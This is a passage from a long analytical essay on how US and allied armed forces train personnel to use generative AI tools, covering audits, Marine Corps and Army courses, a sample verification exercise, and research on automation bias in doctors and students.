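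The auditors also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, out of more than 300. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), an NPR story, four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, which may be the most encouraging of the three figures, because careful teams are supposed to find risks. Some projects were still at an early stage, and ten selected cases can't give a reliable rate for 300. The ten projects also included systems for identifying targets and processing surveillance, so the survey is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

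Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction". Their being in a memo doesn't fully explain why people followed them unevenly, because the January 2026 strategy is a memo too. The strategy has named project leaders, monthly reports to the Deputy Secretary and consequences for funding, while the tenets had a council without a charter. A document's influence seems to depend at least as much on who asks about it every month as on what kind of document it is.

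The GAO recommended a charter for the council and a solution to the staffing problem. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations but hadn't carried them out by 22 October, though that was only eight days after publication. Some older recommendations have been open for much longer. The GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department couldn't fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce. Executive Gov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports that the auditors have now asked Congress to consider ordering the department to finish identifying that workforce. Now that nearly everyone has a chatbot, a school also needs to know which users write target files and which write job descriptions, since they need different courses.

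### Central rules and local discretion

There is a good case for leaving most of the detail to local commanders. The people who write award citations know better than a headquarters in Washington what goes wrong with them. Both the Army and the Marine Corps tell commands to weigh the benefits and risks of AI tools for themselves. Marine Corps University has done so for academic work, with a policy that lets people decide how to work with generative AI and makes them responsible for the accuracy of what they submit. That is sensible for an essay, which a professor will read but nobody will act on. A central rule strict enough for a target file would make essays far too slow to write.

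The case for central rules is strongest where one command's errors harm another. When an analyst uses a chatbot for an intelligence report, the analyst's section saves time, but an uncaught error mostly harms the crews and planners who act on the report. They have no say in how carefully anyone checked it. A section that sets its own standard will tend to check too little, even if everyone in it is conscientious, because it rarely sees the damage.

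This suggests letting units use their own judgement about drafts and internal notes, with a department-wide rule for anything that other commands may act on. The rule could be short, requiring the writer to identify the source of each main claim and the person who opened that source.

Such a rule would also be more useful than the labels the Army and Marine Corps ask for now. So many people use these tools that a large share of military documents may soon need a label disclosing AI use, and readers will then stop noticing it. A note that a named analyst compared the cargo list with the manifest will remain informative however common chatbots become.

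### Before fielding or after

The Pentagon has given GenAI.mil to the force but is still writing the rules for using it. Critics would prefer that the rules come first, and they have an obvious point about targeting, where a beginner's mistakes may harm civilians.

Waiting for doctrine also has drawbacks. The U.S. Army's *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* describes a process that has traditionally taken years, and the hope of shortening it with tools that include generative AI. The department wants new models within 30 days of their release, so a manual that described the weaknesses of a particular chatbot would be out of date by the time it was published. People who have never used a tool are also poorly placed to write about it. The Navy's caution in 2023 was reasonable for public chatbots, but it could not have served as guidance for working with a government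 platform that didn't exist yet.

Some lessons, however, would still hold after the next several models, such as the need to check a summary for omissions. A force could have put these in writing before December 2025, but it has to learn the features of a particular product by using it.

Semper Admin encourages marines to experiment, on the grounds that those who do will learn faster than those who wait for prescriptive guidance. This is surely right for writing better prompts, but not for rare, serious errors, which a force can learn about only by collecting reports from everyone. The January strategy calls for feedback from operators within days, but the measures it names are of speed, use and mission effect, and it does not call for reports of near misses.

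Civil aviation solved a similar problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A military version for AI would be hard to reconcile with rules that make the user alone accountable, because an analyst who expects to be blamed for a false report has good reason to correct it quietly. The rest of the force and the public learned about the Chinese ship from four anonymous sources who spoke to a television network.

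## What armed forces teach now

A Marine Corps order makes personnel responsible for verifying chatbot output, but a 19-year-old Marine may never have seen anyone do it. American forces began teaching the subject on a large scale in 2026, mainly through short courses that encourage people to start using the tools. Public descriptions of these courses contain much less about how to catch a chatbot's errors or when not to use one.

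### Four things a course can teach

Suppose a lieutenant wants to know how long an army driver may work before resting. The answer is in a 60-page regulation on the unit's network.

A course in awareness would teach a lieutenant that a language model can state the wrong figure for drivers' hours as fluently as the right one. Operating skill is knowing how to get a better answer, for example by uploading the current regulation and asking for the paragraph on drivers' hours. Verification means opening the regulation at that paragraph and reading the exceptions below it. The fourth ability is judging when not to use the tool. For example, a lieutenant who already has the regulation open can search it for the word "rest" faster than they can write a prompt.

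People can have one of these abilities without the others. Someone may understand hallucinations well but not know how to find one. Skill in operating the tool can even make people less likely to verify its answers, because someone who writes good prompts gets fewer bad answers and may stop looking for them.

The abilities also need different tests. A quiz can test awareness, and an instructor can judge operating skill from a finished product. Testing verification requires outputs with known errors. The ability to judge when not to use a tool is the easiest to leave out by accident, because students can't practice declining if every exercise requires them to use the chatbot.

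### The Marine Corps course

The largest compulsory course began in May 2026 with the U.S. Marine Corps order *Mandatory Completion of the Basic Artificial Intelligence Course* (2026). Every active and reserve marine must take the online course by 31 December 2026. Marines who join later have 12 months after their entry-level training to take it, and the service encourages its civilian employees to take it too.

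The course lasts about 45 minutes, and marines take it only once. A spokesman, Major Hector Infante, told Military Times (2026) that it consists of interview-style segments in which experts discuss policy and operational uses, and that it covers "responsible use considerations". According to the order, the course emphasises awareness over technical expertise. It includes a practical exercise with links to GenAI.mil. GenAI.mil requires a computer with a government identity card reader, so marines who take the course on their own phones can do the exercise with a commercial chatbot. This is convenient, but some marines will get their first practice on a tool that they are not allowed to use for controlled information.

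The order sets an unusual aim for the course, which is to give marines an "intrinsic motivation to continue their risk-informed experimentation with AI tools" so that they work faster. The words "risk-informed" leave room for caution, but a marine who finished the course and sensibly decided to keep writing evaluations by hand would seem to have missed that aim.

Units can track each completion in the marine's training record. The Marine Corps doesn't seem to have published a total number of completions, so outsiders can't tell how close it is to finishing. A total would be weak evidence of what marines had learned, since neither the order nor Infante's description mentions a test.

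The Marine Corps has about 200,000 active and reserve members, so the 45-minute course will take up roughly 150,000 hours. In the same number of hours, it could send about 4,700 people on a four-day course. Neither choice is obviously better. A short course for everyone makes sense when nearly everyone has a chatbot, but the people who write intelligence reports need more than 45 minutes of training.

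Longer intermediate and advanced courses will be available in the 2027 fiscal year, which began on 1 October 2026, according to the order. (Military Times wrote in May that they would arrive "this fiscal year", meaning by the end of September, but the order is the better source.) They will add to the optional AI and data courses that the U.S. Marine Corps had already listed in *Available Artificial Intelligence and Data Management Training Solutions*.

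### Learning to operate the tools

*Tailoring Generative AI* (Hawkins, 2025) describes a set of guides by the Air Force Research Laboratory, each with sample prompts and uses for one kind of work. The first guides were for managers, administrative staff and human resources, and the laboratory planned others for acquisitions, legal work and public affairs. It was also starting hands-on workshops.

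This approach has an advantage over a general course because human resources clerks learn on the documents they handle every day. The laboratory's Courtney Klement said users needed to understand ethical considerations, write effective prompts and find practical uses for the tool. She didn't list checking the output. A guide for one job would be a good place to teach that, since it could name the record the clerk should check the output against.

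The laboratory also gave people a secure platform to experiment on and collected data on how they used it. The platform was probably NIPRGPT, which GenAI.mil later replaced. Practice on such a platform is safe, but people get better at spotting errors only if they find out when they have missed one. A user who reads a summary, likes it and moves on has practised trusting the tool. The laboratory could have fixed this by including some documents with known answers, so that the platform showed users afterwards what the summary had got wrong.

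Officials often talk about training as a way to increase use. Christopher Clark, the Marine Corps' AI lead, said in July 2026 that training was "driving the adoption" of GenAI.mil, MeriTalk reported. He described some marines as very hesitant and wanted leaders to show them how the platform could help with their daily work. That is reasonable for marines who avoid the tool because they are unfamiliar with it. But others may have good reasons to hesitate, and an instructor whose job is to increase use has little incentive to find out which marines do.

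Clark also thinks ordinary troops needn't understand the algorithms in a neural network but should know how to tinker with AI, according to FedTech's *Digital Transformation Teams Are a Core Part of the Marines’ AI Strategy* (2026). This is mostly right. A clerk can manage without knowing how training adjusts a network, but tinkering won't teach the clerk how quickly small error rates add up over a page.

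#### Fellowships and longer courses

A few marines get far more teaching. In August 2025 the Marine Corps and the Naval Postgraduate School, a graduate university in California for officers, started a five-month fellowship. Padeken (2026) reports in *Inaugural USMC-NPS AI Fellowship Advances AI Workforce, Applications* that each fellow chose a problem from their own work, received instruction and mentoring, and presented the results to Marine Corps leaders and the school's faculty. One fellow, a corporal in a battalion's maintenance facility, wanted to build a language-model tool to help with repair paperwork. In March 2026 the Marine Corps called for nominations for another round (U.S. Marine Corps, *FY26-2 Artificial Intelligence Fellowship Programs*, 2026).

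Choosing the problem is good practice in judgement, because the fellow has to decide which part of a job suits the tool. Captain Stephen Steckler, another fellow, said he wanted AI to streamline an existing process and not "to do our jobs for us". But a fellow who found after two months that a spreadsheet would work better might feel awkward presenting that result. The school could encourage fellows to report such results by giving them as much credit as a working tool.

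In June 2026, Marine Corps Information Command ran a four-day pilot course on AI agents at Fort Meade, Maryland. *Agentic AI Commanders Course* (Smith, 2026) describes it as an advanced course in using agents responsibly, with marines, sailors, civilians and industry experts taking part. Commanders need this training because an agent may take several actions before anyone reads its output, so they have to decide in advance where it must stop and wait for a person.

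### How the Army trains its doctrine writers

The most detailed public account of a training plan is the U.S. Army's February 2026 description of how the Combined Arms Doctrine Directorate at Fort Leavenworth was teaching its writers to use language models. The directorate writes manuals that soldiers across the Army rely on, so a false statement in one could mislead many readers.

Every doctrine writer gets basic training with approved tools. Each division of the directorate also trains one expert, whom the plan calls a "master gunner" after the sergeants who advise tank units on gunnery. The directorate is adding good practice with AI to the course for new doctrine writers and working with industry on a tool designed for writing doctrine.

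The writers use the models for modest tasks, such as searching hundreds of texts for historical examples, simplifying prose and looking for ideas. Lieutenant Colonel Scott McMahan, who helped design the plan, once gave a tool some initial thoughts and got back three paragraphs, of which the writers kept one sentence. He told Task & Purpose, for its article *Your next Army Field Manual might be written with AI*, that he also gives the tool 10, 20 or 30 reports at a time and asks what they have in common. The writers then take the resulting text to experts on the subject.

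The directorate teaches verification more explicitly than the other programmes. Its director, Richard Creed, said people would review every line a model produced. McMahan said the most common hallucination was an invented source, such as a 1994 Military Review article by a Colonel Jones, and that he was "paid to check it". An invented article is fairly easy to catch because the writer looks for it and finds nothing.

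A list of what 30 reports have in common is much harder to check. Reading the list won't show whether the model missed a pattern, or whether a claim about all 30 reports is true of only 22. The writer could choose three reports at random, note their main points before looking at the model's list, and then compare. If a fifth of the reports contradict a claim, three random reports have about an even chance of including one of them. The writer would need to check about ten to be 90% sure of finding an exception.

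In a case that worries the Army more, a model wrote a question for a doctrine test from an outdated manual, and the user noticed only because they were an expert on the topic. Creed rightly concluded that the directorate's people must "know their business". But the Army also says that the search tool for historical examples especially helps new writers, who are the least likely to recognise an old rule. They could partly make up for this by checking the date of every manual the model used against the Army's list of current publications.

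Creed compared the plan to medical training, in which every soldier learns some first aid and each platoon has a medic. The comparison explains the division of labour well, but a writer who hasn't noticed an error, unlike a soldier with a bleeding leg, has no reason to call for help. The master gunner would be more useful if they also inspected a few finished documents that nobody had complained about.

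### "A motivated young officer"

McMahan advises writers to treat the tool like a "resourceful and motivated young officer who might not know all the information", a line repeated in DefenseScoop's *Army says it’s using AI to help produce doctrine*. The comparison appeals to the Army because most of its majors and colonels have supervised lieutenants for years. They know that a lieutenant needs a clear task and some background, that the first draft will need work, and that the person who signs the document is responsible for it, and they can apply the same habits to a chatbot.

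The comparison also fits the error with the outdated manual, because a keen lieutenant could easily have used the wrong edition.

The comparison of a language model to a lieutenant doesn't fit the article by Colonel Jones. A lieutenant who can't find a source will normally admit it, because inventing one could end a career. A supervisor who has worked with honest lieutenants for 15 years may therefore check whether an article supports the argument without first checking that it exists. The CIA technology chief who compared language models to a crazy, drunk friend described the risk of invented sources better, although people can usually tell when a friend is drunk, and a language model may give no such warning.

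A colonel who has seen a lieutenant handle a hard problem well can reasonably stop checking the lieutenant's work on easy ones. A model's abilities are less even. It may summarise a difficult treaty correctly and then give the wrong paragraph number from a simple regulation, so good work on the treaty is weak evidence that the number is right.

A lieutenant who gets a figure wrong can usually explain how it happened, for example by saying that the figure came from last year's table. When asked for the source of a figure, a chatbot generates a plausible explanation, which may not describe how it produced the figure. The lieutenant will probably remember being corrected, but correcting a chatbot in one conversation may have no effect on the next, unless the software stores the correction.

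A model that gets a regulation wrong may repeat the error to thousands of users in the same week, whereas lieutenants in different units make different mistakes, and their supervisors will catch many of them. This is a reason to report a model's errors centrally, which is rarely done for a lieutenant's minor mistakes.

The comparison with a lieutenant understates the model's usefulness in one respect. A lieutenant gets tired and may resent being asked for a fifth draft, but a user can get ten versions from a model, or have it criticize its own argument, with almost no extra effort.

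Comparing the tool to a lieutenant is good enough for a first lesson on how to give it a task. For a lesson on checking its work, an instructor could add that this lieutenant sometimes makes up sources, sounds equally sure of everything and may forget the conversation by the next day. Most colonels would then think of tasks they wouldn't give to such an officer.

### Who learns to decline

The table sorts the American programmes by what their public descriptions cover.

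| Programme | Audience | Length | Main content | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps basic course | All marines | 45 minutes | Awareness, some operating skill | Record of completion |
| Air Force Research Laboratory guides and workshops | Staff in particular jobs | Not stated | Operating skill, some awareness | Not stated |
| Army training for doctrine writers | Every writer in the directorate | Not stated | Operating skill, verification | Not stated |
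| Marine Corps pilot course on agents | Marines, sailors, civilians | 4 days | Operating skill, probably some judgement | Not stated |
| Marine Corps fellowship | Selected marines | 5 months | Building a tool, choosing where it fits | Presentation to leaders and faculty |

None of the course descriptions lists declining to use an AI tool as something students practise. Instructors may well discuss it, since "responsible use" could include it, but discussion alone gives students no experience of telling a superior that the chatbot was the wrong choice.

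DefenseScoop reported that the military's top authority on bomb disposal technology had warned its technicians not to upload closely guarded technical material to AI models, including the Pentagon's own. Technicians can follow this instruction without estimating probabilities, but it covers only the danger of revealing information. They also need to know whether to trust a chatbot's answer about a fuse when the question contains nothing secret.

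The public course descriptions don't mention Maven, target files or intelligence reports either, but forces probably teach much of that work inside units or on classified networks. The White House's curriculum for national security personnel could set a common minimum. That minimum should include teaching image analysts to work out how many alerts will be false when targets are rare, and giving people who write intelligence reports practice in finding what a summary left out.

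Military academies have more time to teach this. West Point requires its cadets to study computing, but its compulsory international relations course could also teach them when not to use an AI tool, without teaching any programming. For example, an instructor could give cadets a chatbot's account of a border dispute, along with the treaty it is meant to summarise, and ask which parts of the account they would present to a general.

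#### Outside the United States

Most of the public detail is American, but that does not mean other forces teach less. The British government's 2025 training campaign for civil servants, One Big Thing, was about AI and included civilians in the Ministry of Defence. JSP 936, the British directive on AI, gives military schools a reason to teach the subject but leaves them to decide what a clerk or a targeting officer needs to know.

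Australia's first government-wide AI policy, from 2024, strongly recommended basic AI training for all staff, but it didn't apply to the defence portfolio. Australia's forces can still adopt the idea, and the country's civilian teaching materials would suit much of their office work. A lesson on when not to use AI would best start with a question from Canada's guide for federal officials, which is whether the user could recognise inaccurate content. A NATO school could turn that question into an exercise for staff from several countries.

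### Certificates and career-long training

The US Air Force has several plans to go beyond single courses. Its April 2026 talent plan aims to give everyone basic AI literacy and sets stricter requirements for specialists. According to Military Times' *Air Force releases plan to recruit, retain AI professionals* (2026), people in AI jobs will have to prove their skills, where previously they only had to complete a course. That is a clear improvement, but specialists are probably not the people most likely to mistake a fluent answer for a fact. A force could reasonably ask ordinary analysts, too, to prove that they can find an error in a chatbot's report.

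In August the command that runs most Air Force training issued guidance that makes data and AI literacy a core subject from basic training through professional military education (Air Education and Training Command, 2026).

RAND, an American research institute, proposed a way to organise such training in a report published that month. Air Force Times' *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (2026) describes a system of "stackable" certificates, short qualifications that build towards a larger one. They would cover AI, data literacy and cyber operations, with different content for different careers. RAND would start with officers and warrant officers and thinks the system could later include enlisted personnel and civilians.

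In February 2024, the Air Force announced the return of warrant officers, who are technical specialists. *Should U.S. Air Force Warrant Officers Attend Professional Military Education?* (Atkinson and Clague, 2025), a RAND study, examines whether they should go to the military's schools. Certificates would partly avoid this question, since warrant officers could earn them while working in their units. RAND also suggests that the Air Force consider counting certificates towards promotions and assignments.

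RAND argues that the Air Force should treat technological fluency as part of readiness rather than as a "one-time educational requirement". A series of certificates would suit tools that change every few months better than a single course. It would also let the Air Force give more training to people whose errors could do more harm.

The first certificate should include at least one exercise in finding an error and one in refusing a task, because beginners have access to the same chatbot as experts. The natural sequence of awareness, then prompting, then verification and declining would leave these skills for advanced students. Certificates also need to expire, because newer models may fail in different places. If certificates count towards promotion, people will collect them whether or not they learn anything, so the tests have to be hard to pass by clicking through.

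RAND found few assessments of stackable certificates in military or government organisations, so it recommends piloting the certificates and studying the outcomes before the Air Force adopts them widely. This is probably the most useful part of the proposal, since many of the other programmes began at full scale.

Air Force Materiel Command, which buys and maintains the service's equipment, has published a plan that puts training before new tools. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* reports that the command will spend about six months listing its data, AI uses and staff skills. It will then assign responsibilities and train staff before promoting approved AI platforms, and it must meet each phase's criteria before starting the next. The order is sensible, but the training comes late for ordinary chatbots because staff already have GenAI.mil.

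The command's documents also use the term "super intelligence", because an executive order that President Trump signed in September 2026 required federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The new term could reasonably lead recruits to expect the software to get details such as paragraph numbers right, so awareness courses will now have to explain that the change of name has not made it more accurate.

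### A sample exercise

The following exercise is an illustration, and its details are invented. It takes about an hour and needs no secret information.

A battalion has to send 12 lorries to a depot at six the next morning. Each weighs 18 tonnes when loaded, and there are two possible routes, each with a bridge. The previous afternoon, a staff officer gave a chatbot three documents, four pages in all, and asked for a summary and a recommendation. Students receive the documents and this summary:

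*The north bridge can carry 20 tonnes and is suitable for the convoy. The south bridge can carry 30 tonnes but adds 40 minutes to the journey. Rain is unlikely before noon. Recommend the north route.*

The first document is an engineer's report from 3 March, which gives both weight limits. The second is a weather forecast. The third is a short update from 9 March, which lowers the north bridge's limit to 12 tonnes because of flood damage. The summary used the old limit.

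Students have 15 minutes to decide whether they would sign the recommendation. Those who look for a source for each statement will find "20 tonnes" in the first report and may stop there. To catch the error, they have to check whether anything newer contradicts the figure. The doctrine writers' model made the same kind of mistake when it used an old manual.

Half the class should receive a version in which the update confirms the limit of 20 tonnes, so that the summary is correct. Otherwise students will learn that every exercise contains an error and will just announce that they have found one. If nine out of ten students refuse to sign the faulty summary but six out of ten also refuse to sign the correct one, the class is mostly suspicious. If only one out of ten refuses the correct summary, the instructor has much better evidence that the students can check. The instructor should save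 both summaries beforehand, because a live chatbot might produce a correct answer on the day.

The students then discuss whether the officer should have used the chatbot. Reading four pages takes about ten minutes, so the tool saved very little time, and the officer had all evening. The error could have put an 18-tonne lorry on a bridge that can hold only 12 tonnes. The best answer is to read the documents and perhaps use the chatbot afterwards to tidy the wording of the movement order.

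Next, the instructor changes the scenario so that the officer has 400 pages of engineer reports and one hour. Refusing to use the tool is no longer the obvious answer. Students could ask it to find every passage about either bridge and give the date of each. They could then run an ordinary word search for the bridges' names, in case the tool missed any, and read the passages themselves.

A yes-or-no decision is easy to guess, so a grade should depend on several cases and on the students' reasons. Someone who guesses has a one in two chance of getting one case right, but only a one in 64 chance of getting six right. At least one of the six should leave no time for a proper check. For example, the lorries leave in ten minutes and the staff can't open the engineer reports on a bridge. A good student might phone the engineer who inspected it.

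## Whether training changes how people use the tools

Armed forces are giving AI courses to hundreds of thousands of people with very little evidence that learning to catch errors in class leads to catching them on duty. A student who refuses to sign the faulty convoy summary has caught a planted error soon after an instructor warned the class that such errors exist. The same student must be able to catch one six months later, at two in the morning, when nobody has mentioned errors and the brigade is waiting for the movement order.

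### What would count as proof

A convincing test would assign people to training at random, since those who volunteer for an AI course may already be more careful than those who avoid it. About three months later, trained and untrained people would do realistic work with a tool whose output contained planted errors. Researchers would count how often people accepted the errors and how often they rejected correct output, because a course that taught people to reject everything would appear successful on the first count alone.

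They would also need each person's own answer from before the advice appeared. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the machine agreed from the start. This is the problem with the West Point figures on algorithm aversion.

None of the military experiments described so far meets this standard. The West Point cadets were not randomly assigned to their education, and the experiments with Israeli personnel tested reactions to AI advice and its explanations, not the effect of a course. Kahn and colleagues describe the behavioural research on automation bias in armed forces as limited. An armed force may have run a better trial without publishing it.

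Such a trial wouldn't be especially hard to run. The Marine Corps has to put about 200,000 people through its 45-minute course by the end of 2026. It could have randomly assigned marines to take the course in June or December, and tested both groups in September. If each marine were shown one planted error, about 390 marines in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who accepted it. The Marine Corps would need more people if it randomly assigned whole units, because marines in the same unit pick up each other's habits.

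### Doctors who had taken a course

The nearest evidence comes from medicine. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial with doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. The course was far longer than anything most marines will get, and it covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those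 with unaltered recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points.

That gap is an average over all six cases, but only three of them had planted errors. If the whole gap came from those three, the bad advice lowered the doctors' scores by about 28 points on each.

Fluent wrong answers still misled these doctors after twenty hours of teaching. But the trial can't show that the course was useless, because every participant had taken it. Untrained doctors might have lost 28 or 40 points on the same cases.

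Another trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, has a similar limitation because all the doctors in it were trained. A random half then got access to a language model. They scored 71.4%, and the doctors without it scored 42.6%. The researchers conclude that doctors critically need AI education, but the trial measured the value of the tool rather than the training. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who could use it. Some of them must have ignored good advice or never asked for it, and a course aimed only at making doctors more suspicious of the model could have made that worse.

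Expertise in the subject only partly protects people from wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct so that the readers would trust the system. New users can come to trust a decent chatbot in the same way, because its early answers are often correct.

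Like the Pakistani doctors, an intelligence analyst has professional training, a written case, a time limit and an optional AI tool that writes well. But the doctors were given all the facts of the case, and an analyst often doesn't know which report is missing. An analyst may also never learn what a ship was carrying, while doctors find out what was wrong with many of their patients. Both differences suggest that analysts would find planted errors harder to catch.

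### What a short lesson can do

In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian school students, most of them 18, to two groups. Half read a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, which took about four minutes. The others read only a brief introduction. All then solved eight mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, four of which were wrong.

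| | Read the full text | Read the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted wrong recommendations | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Accepted right recommendations | 63.2% | 80.9% |
| Difference | 14.5 points | 25.0 points |

A student with good judgement would accept far more of the right recommendations than of the wrong ones. The students who had read the full text did worse by that measure because they had become more suspicious of all the recommendations.

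The sample was so small that the true effect on accepting wrong answers could be anything from a fall of about 27 points to a rise of about 13. The rejections of right answers are also hard to interpret. Students who declined ChatGPT's recommendation then had to solve the puzzle with its answer removed from the options. If the recommendation was right, a student who declined it to work the puzzle out themselves, which is a good habit, would still count as having rejected a right answer.

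Students in the experiment rejected a wrong answer 69 times but then found the right answer in only 22 of those cases. A lieutenant who correctly distrusts a chatbot's figure for drivers' hours likewise still has to find the real one.

Other experiments with short texts have had better results. Puppart and Aru cite one in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of mistake, and another in which a warning that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance. This warning may have worked because it told people where to expect errors. General warnings seem to be less effective. TRR 318, a German research centre, reports that when its researchers urged participants to be sceptical of an AI that classified shapes, the participants tended to perform worse.

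A workshop that included practice had more encouraging results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-hour session for French pupils aged 13 to 15. The pupils predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, they and a comparison group used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out important information.

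The trained pupils accepted 51.5% of the poor prompts, compared with 66.7% in the comparison group. When they did accept one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% in the other group. Their final answers scored only slightly higher, at 11.4 points out of 20 compared with 10.3.

Which classes got the workshop depended on school timetables, so the trained pupils may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test, and those who took it may have been keener. Clerc and colleagues also say that their workshop didn't cover checking facts against outside sources or deciding when not to use AI at all. A staff could reasonably use the method to teach people to question an answer, but the results don't show that it would get an analyst to open the manifest.

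Research on health advice has come closer to teaching people when not to use an AI tool. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, researchers assigned 592 Australian adults without a university education to an animation, a set of images or neither. They then asked how likely participants were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, on a scale up to 5. For risky questions, which would normally need a clinician, the average was 3.12 without teaching, 2.69 with the images and 2.42 with the animation. For safer questions, the teaching made no difference.

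A military school should want this pattern, since people became more cautious only where an error would do harm. But they only reported what they intended to do, and none of them had a boss waiting for an answer.

People's reports about themselves can be a poor guide to how they use AI tools. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who played the part of a language model in training later rated their own AI literacy higher than a comparison group did. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' descriptions of their own attitudes and habits didn't reliably predict how they used the chatbot. A school can therefore learn very little from an end-of-course feedback form about whether students will check an AI-generated summary.

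### Practice with a machine that fails

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, 2008) tested whether experiencing failures in training works better than hearing about them. Engineering students supervised the life support system of a simulated spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail, but only half saw it fail in training, when it missed two of ten faults.

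In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly nine times and then missed a fault. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% failed to notice it in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced failures. This is one of the largest training effects in this field, though it comes from 23 people tested on the same day.

When the aid missed another fault, the two groups did almost equally well. The second group had learned from one real failure what the first had learned in training. Training with failures therefore lets people have their first bad experience where it does no damage, rather than on operations, where the aid might miss the two families downstairs.

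Practice with missed alarms had made students watch for missed alarms, but the benefit didn't extend to false diagnoses. At the end of the test, the aid detected a fault but gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, students who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but didn't watch more closely for missed faults.

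This finding matters for designing a military course because a class that practises only on false statements, such as an invented regulation, will probably learn to look for those and may be no better at noticing what a summary leaves out. The course needs separate exercises for invented sources, outdated figures and omissions, and probably for each kind of tool. The experiment applies fairly directly to a watch officer who monitors alerts. A chatbot user faces more varied errors, so the practice may transfer even less.

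About a fifth of the students who followed the false diagnosis had looked at all the information they needed to reject it. A supervisor who only asks whether someone opened the source would miss this mistake.

Measured against the standard of proof, each of these studies falls short somewhere.

| Participants | Training assigned at random | Errors in the advice | Counted wrongly rejected advice | Delay before the test |
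|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistani doctors given planted errors | No, all were trained | Yes | No | Not stated |
| Estonian students | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| French pupils | No | Weak prompts instead | Only for prompts | Two days |
| Australian adults | Yes | No advice given | No | Not stated |
| Engineering students | Not stated | Yes | No | Same day |

### Changing the screen

A force can also change what the tool shows users instead of giving them more training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors, all trained in AI, used ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. A random half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each recommendation, coloured according to the average rating it received from three other language models. These doctors scored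 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9.

The researchers had written the errors themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. The traffic light would probably have worked well on an invented cargo but poorly on a popular falsehood that all four models had learned.

Another idea is to make users commit to an answer before they see the machine's. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred to an AI more when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested screens that made people decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. People followed wrong advice less often with these screens than with ordinary explanations. The designs that worked best also tended to be the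 ones people liked least, which matters if a service judges its tools by how many people use them.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer doesn't always improve the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources alone, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. Deference helps when the machine is usually right. The order matters more for a target file, where a wrong answer does far more harm than a slow one. Deciding first is also hard with a summary, because nobody can write down their own view of 40 reports without reading them. An analyst could still write down beforehand what the summary ought to mention, such as any civilians in the building.

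Explanations of AI advice have a mixed record. *AI Consilium* also describes an experiment in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't restore their accuracy. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and concluded that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias, and that poor ones are most likely to mislead inexperienced professionals who know little about AI. Their review left out preprints and conference papers and stopped in April 2025, so it covers much more research on older decision aids than on today's chatbots.

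*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, an influential 2010 review, stated that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is still a fair reading of the evidence if "prevent" means "eliminate". But the missed alarms in the spacecraft experiment show that the right practice can make one kind of error much rarer, which would still be worthwhile for a military force.

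### The Patriot crews of 2003

The best-known military failure of this kind involved Patriot crews who had received a lot of training. Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based defence against aircraft and missiles. Its computers classify the objects its radar detects, and crews can let it fire automatically or approve each shot.

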